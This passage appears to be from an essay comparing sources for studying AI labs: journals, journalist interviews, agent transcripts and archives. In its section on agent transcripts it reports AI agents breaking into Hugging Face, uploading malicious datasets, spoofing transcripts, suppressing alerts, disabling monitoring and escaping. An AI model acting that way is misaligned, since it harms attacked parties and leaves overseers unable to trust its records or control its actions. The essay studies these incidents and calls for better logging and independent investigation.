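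The lines he quotes from his journal are stronger evidence than the rest because he wrote them at the time. When his manager suggested that he work longer hours to fit in the projects he believed in, he wrote, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like". But readers see only the entries he chose. Brockman's journal became public through a lawsuit, in which his opponents had every reason to look for passages that embarrassed him. Because both selections are partial, a historian would want to read both journals in full.

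### Reporting from about 260 people

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI based on interviews with around 260 people, correspondence and other documents, according to the book's Wikipedia article. Hao interviewed more than ten times as many people as Field and colleagues, but she also reported from other parts of the world, and only some of the 260 could have known OpenAI from the inside. She had visited the company's offices earlier, when she wrote about it for *MIT Technology Review*.

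Reporters have some advantages over academic interviewers. They can spend years winning one person's trust, return to that person when news breaks, and accept documents that an employee was not supposed to share. According to Penguin Random House's description of *Empire of AI*, Hao "maintained deep sourcing within the company" and followed the board's dismissal of Altman and his return. This is advertising, but the dismissal is a good test of such reporting because few people took part in it and they disagreed about the reasons.

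Hao published her account a year before the trial in Oakland, so readers can compare it with what McCauley, Murati and others later said under oath. Agreement between the two is less reassuring than it seems, because the same few people may have both talked to Hao and testified, and a mistaken memory could appear in both places. An email from the week of the dismissal would be a better check than a second interview with the same person.

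Hao chose what to print, but her sources had already chosen whether to talk and which documents to hand over. Hao has said that OpenAI promised for months to cooperate and never did, while Altman wrote that the company had taken part in only two books about it, neither of them hers. This doesn't make her account wrong, but people who had left or were unhappy may have shaped it more than those who thought the company was working well, much as frustrated film-makers shaped Powdermaker's study of Hollywood.

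Reporters usually keep their notes private to protect sources, so outsiders can check a book's claims against other evidence but not against what the interviewees said. The same is true of most ethnographies, but an ethnographer may have seen the events firsthand, while a reporter reconstructing a closed meeting has only other people's accounts of it.

### What agents' transcripts preserve

AI agents leave a kind of record that NASA's engineers and newspaper editors did not. As an agent works, the system can save the instructions it received, the commands it ran, the results and its written reasoning. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, these records let them study behaviour that no person had watched. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers 26 June to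 13 July.

The transcripts preserve some fine detail. In one, an agent inferred that another agent was probably behind an account that had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, and it decided not to take part. Researchers studying people rarely get a written record, made at the time, of why someone refused to join in. As with people, the agent's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of what it did.

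OpenAI's systems determined what was saved, and the company could redact the report, though the investigators say this did not affect their conclusions except where noted. The agents also affected the record. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Boone reports that Bonta's lawsuit cites an OpenAI disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The best check is a log the agents could not reach. Hugging Face's servers may hold one, since a victim's records of an attack don't depend on the attacker's.

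Even a perfect transcript would not show what staff noticed or why they acted as they did. The California Attorney General alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Transcripts could show when those signs appeared, but not whether OpenAI ignored them or missed them, which are very different failures. Records of who opened which alert would help, as would the messages staff sent each other at the time, but if someone decided to do nothing, the reason may not be written down anywhere.

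METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. According to The Decoder, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Companies could also have the staff responsible write a short note, before anyone knows how serious the incident is, on what they noticed and why they thought the test was safe to run. The note would take little time to write and would be more useful to a later researcher than a careful explanation written six months afterwards.

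### Questions for the archive and questions for the observer

For some questions, good records are better than an observer. They can establish the wording of a rule on a given day, which test results staff had seen, who approved a launch, and the order of events. They also cover the years before any researcher arrived, and several rooms at once. The gradual acceptance of O-ring damage that Vaughan found at NASA took most of a decade. An ethnographer who spent 1984 there would probably have come to see the damage as routine, as everyone around her did.

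Records are a much weaker guide to what people understood each other to mean. Vaughan learned from interviews and testimony that NASA's engineers expressed real worry through understatement, saying that something could lead to "a long day" or "a bad day". Someone with only the memos would have taken the official word "catastrophe" for alarm and might have passed over "a long day". Vaughan could correct for this because engineers had explained themselves to investigators and then to her. A researcher studying a frontier lab who had its files but nobody willing to explain them would make the Commission's mistakes.

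Files also contain little about objections that people decided not to make. An observer who notices someone holding back an objection can ask about it the same afternoon, but a historian interviewing that person years later would need to know there had been one.

The hardest problem is that archives tend to open only after something has gone wrong. Vaughan was fortunate that the Commission had demanded documents on the boosters going back to the start of the shuttle programme, so she could study the launches that succeeded as well as the one that failed. A lawsuit over one break-in may produce files on that break-in and little else. Researchers would then know how staff behaved before the break-in, but not whether they had behaved the same way before uneventful tests, or whether a similar warning had once led them to stop.
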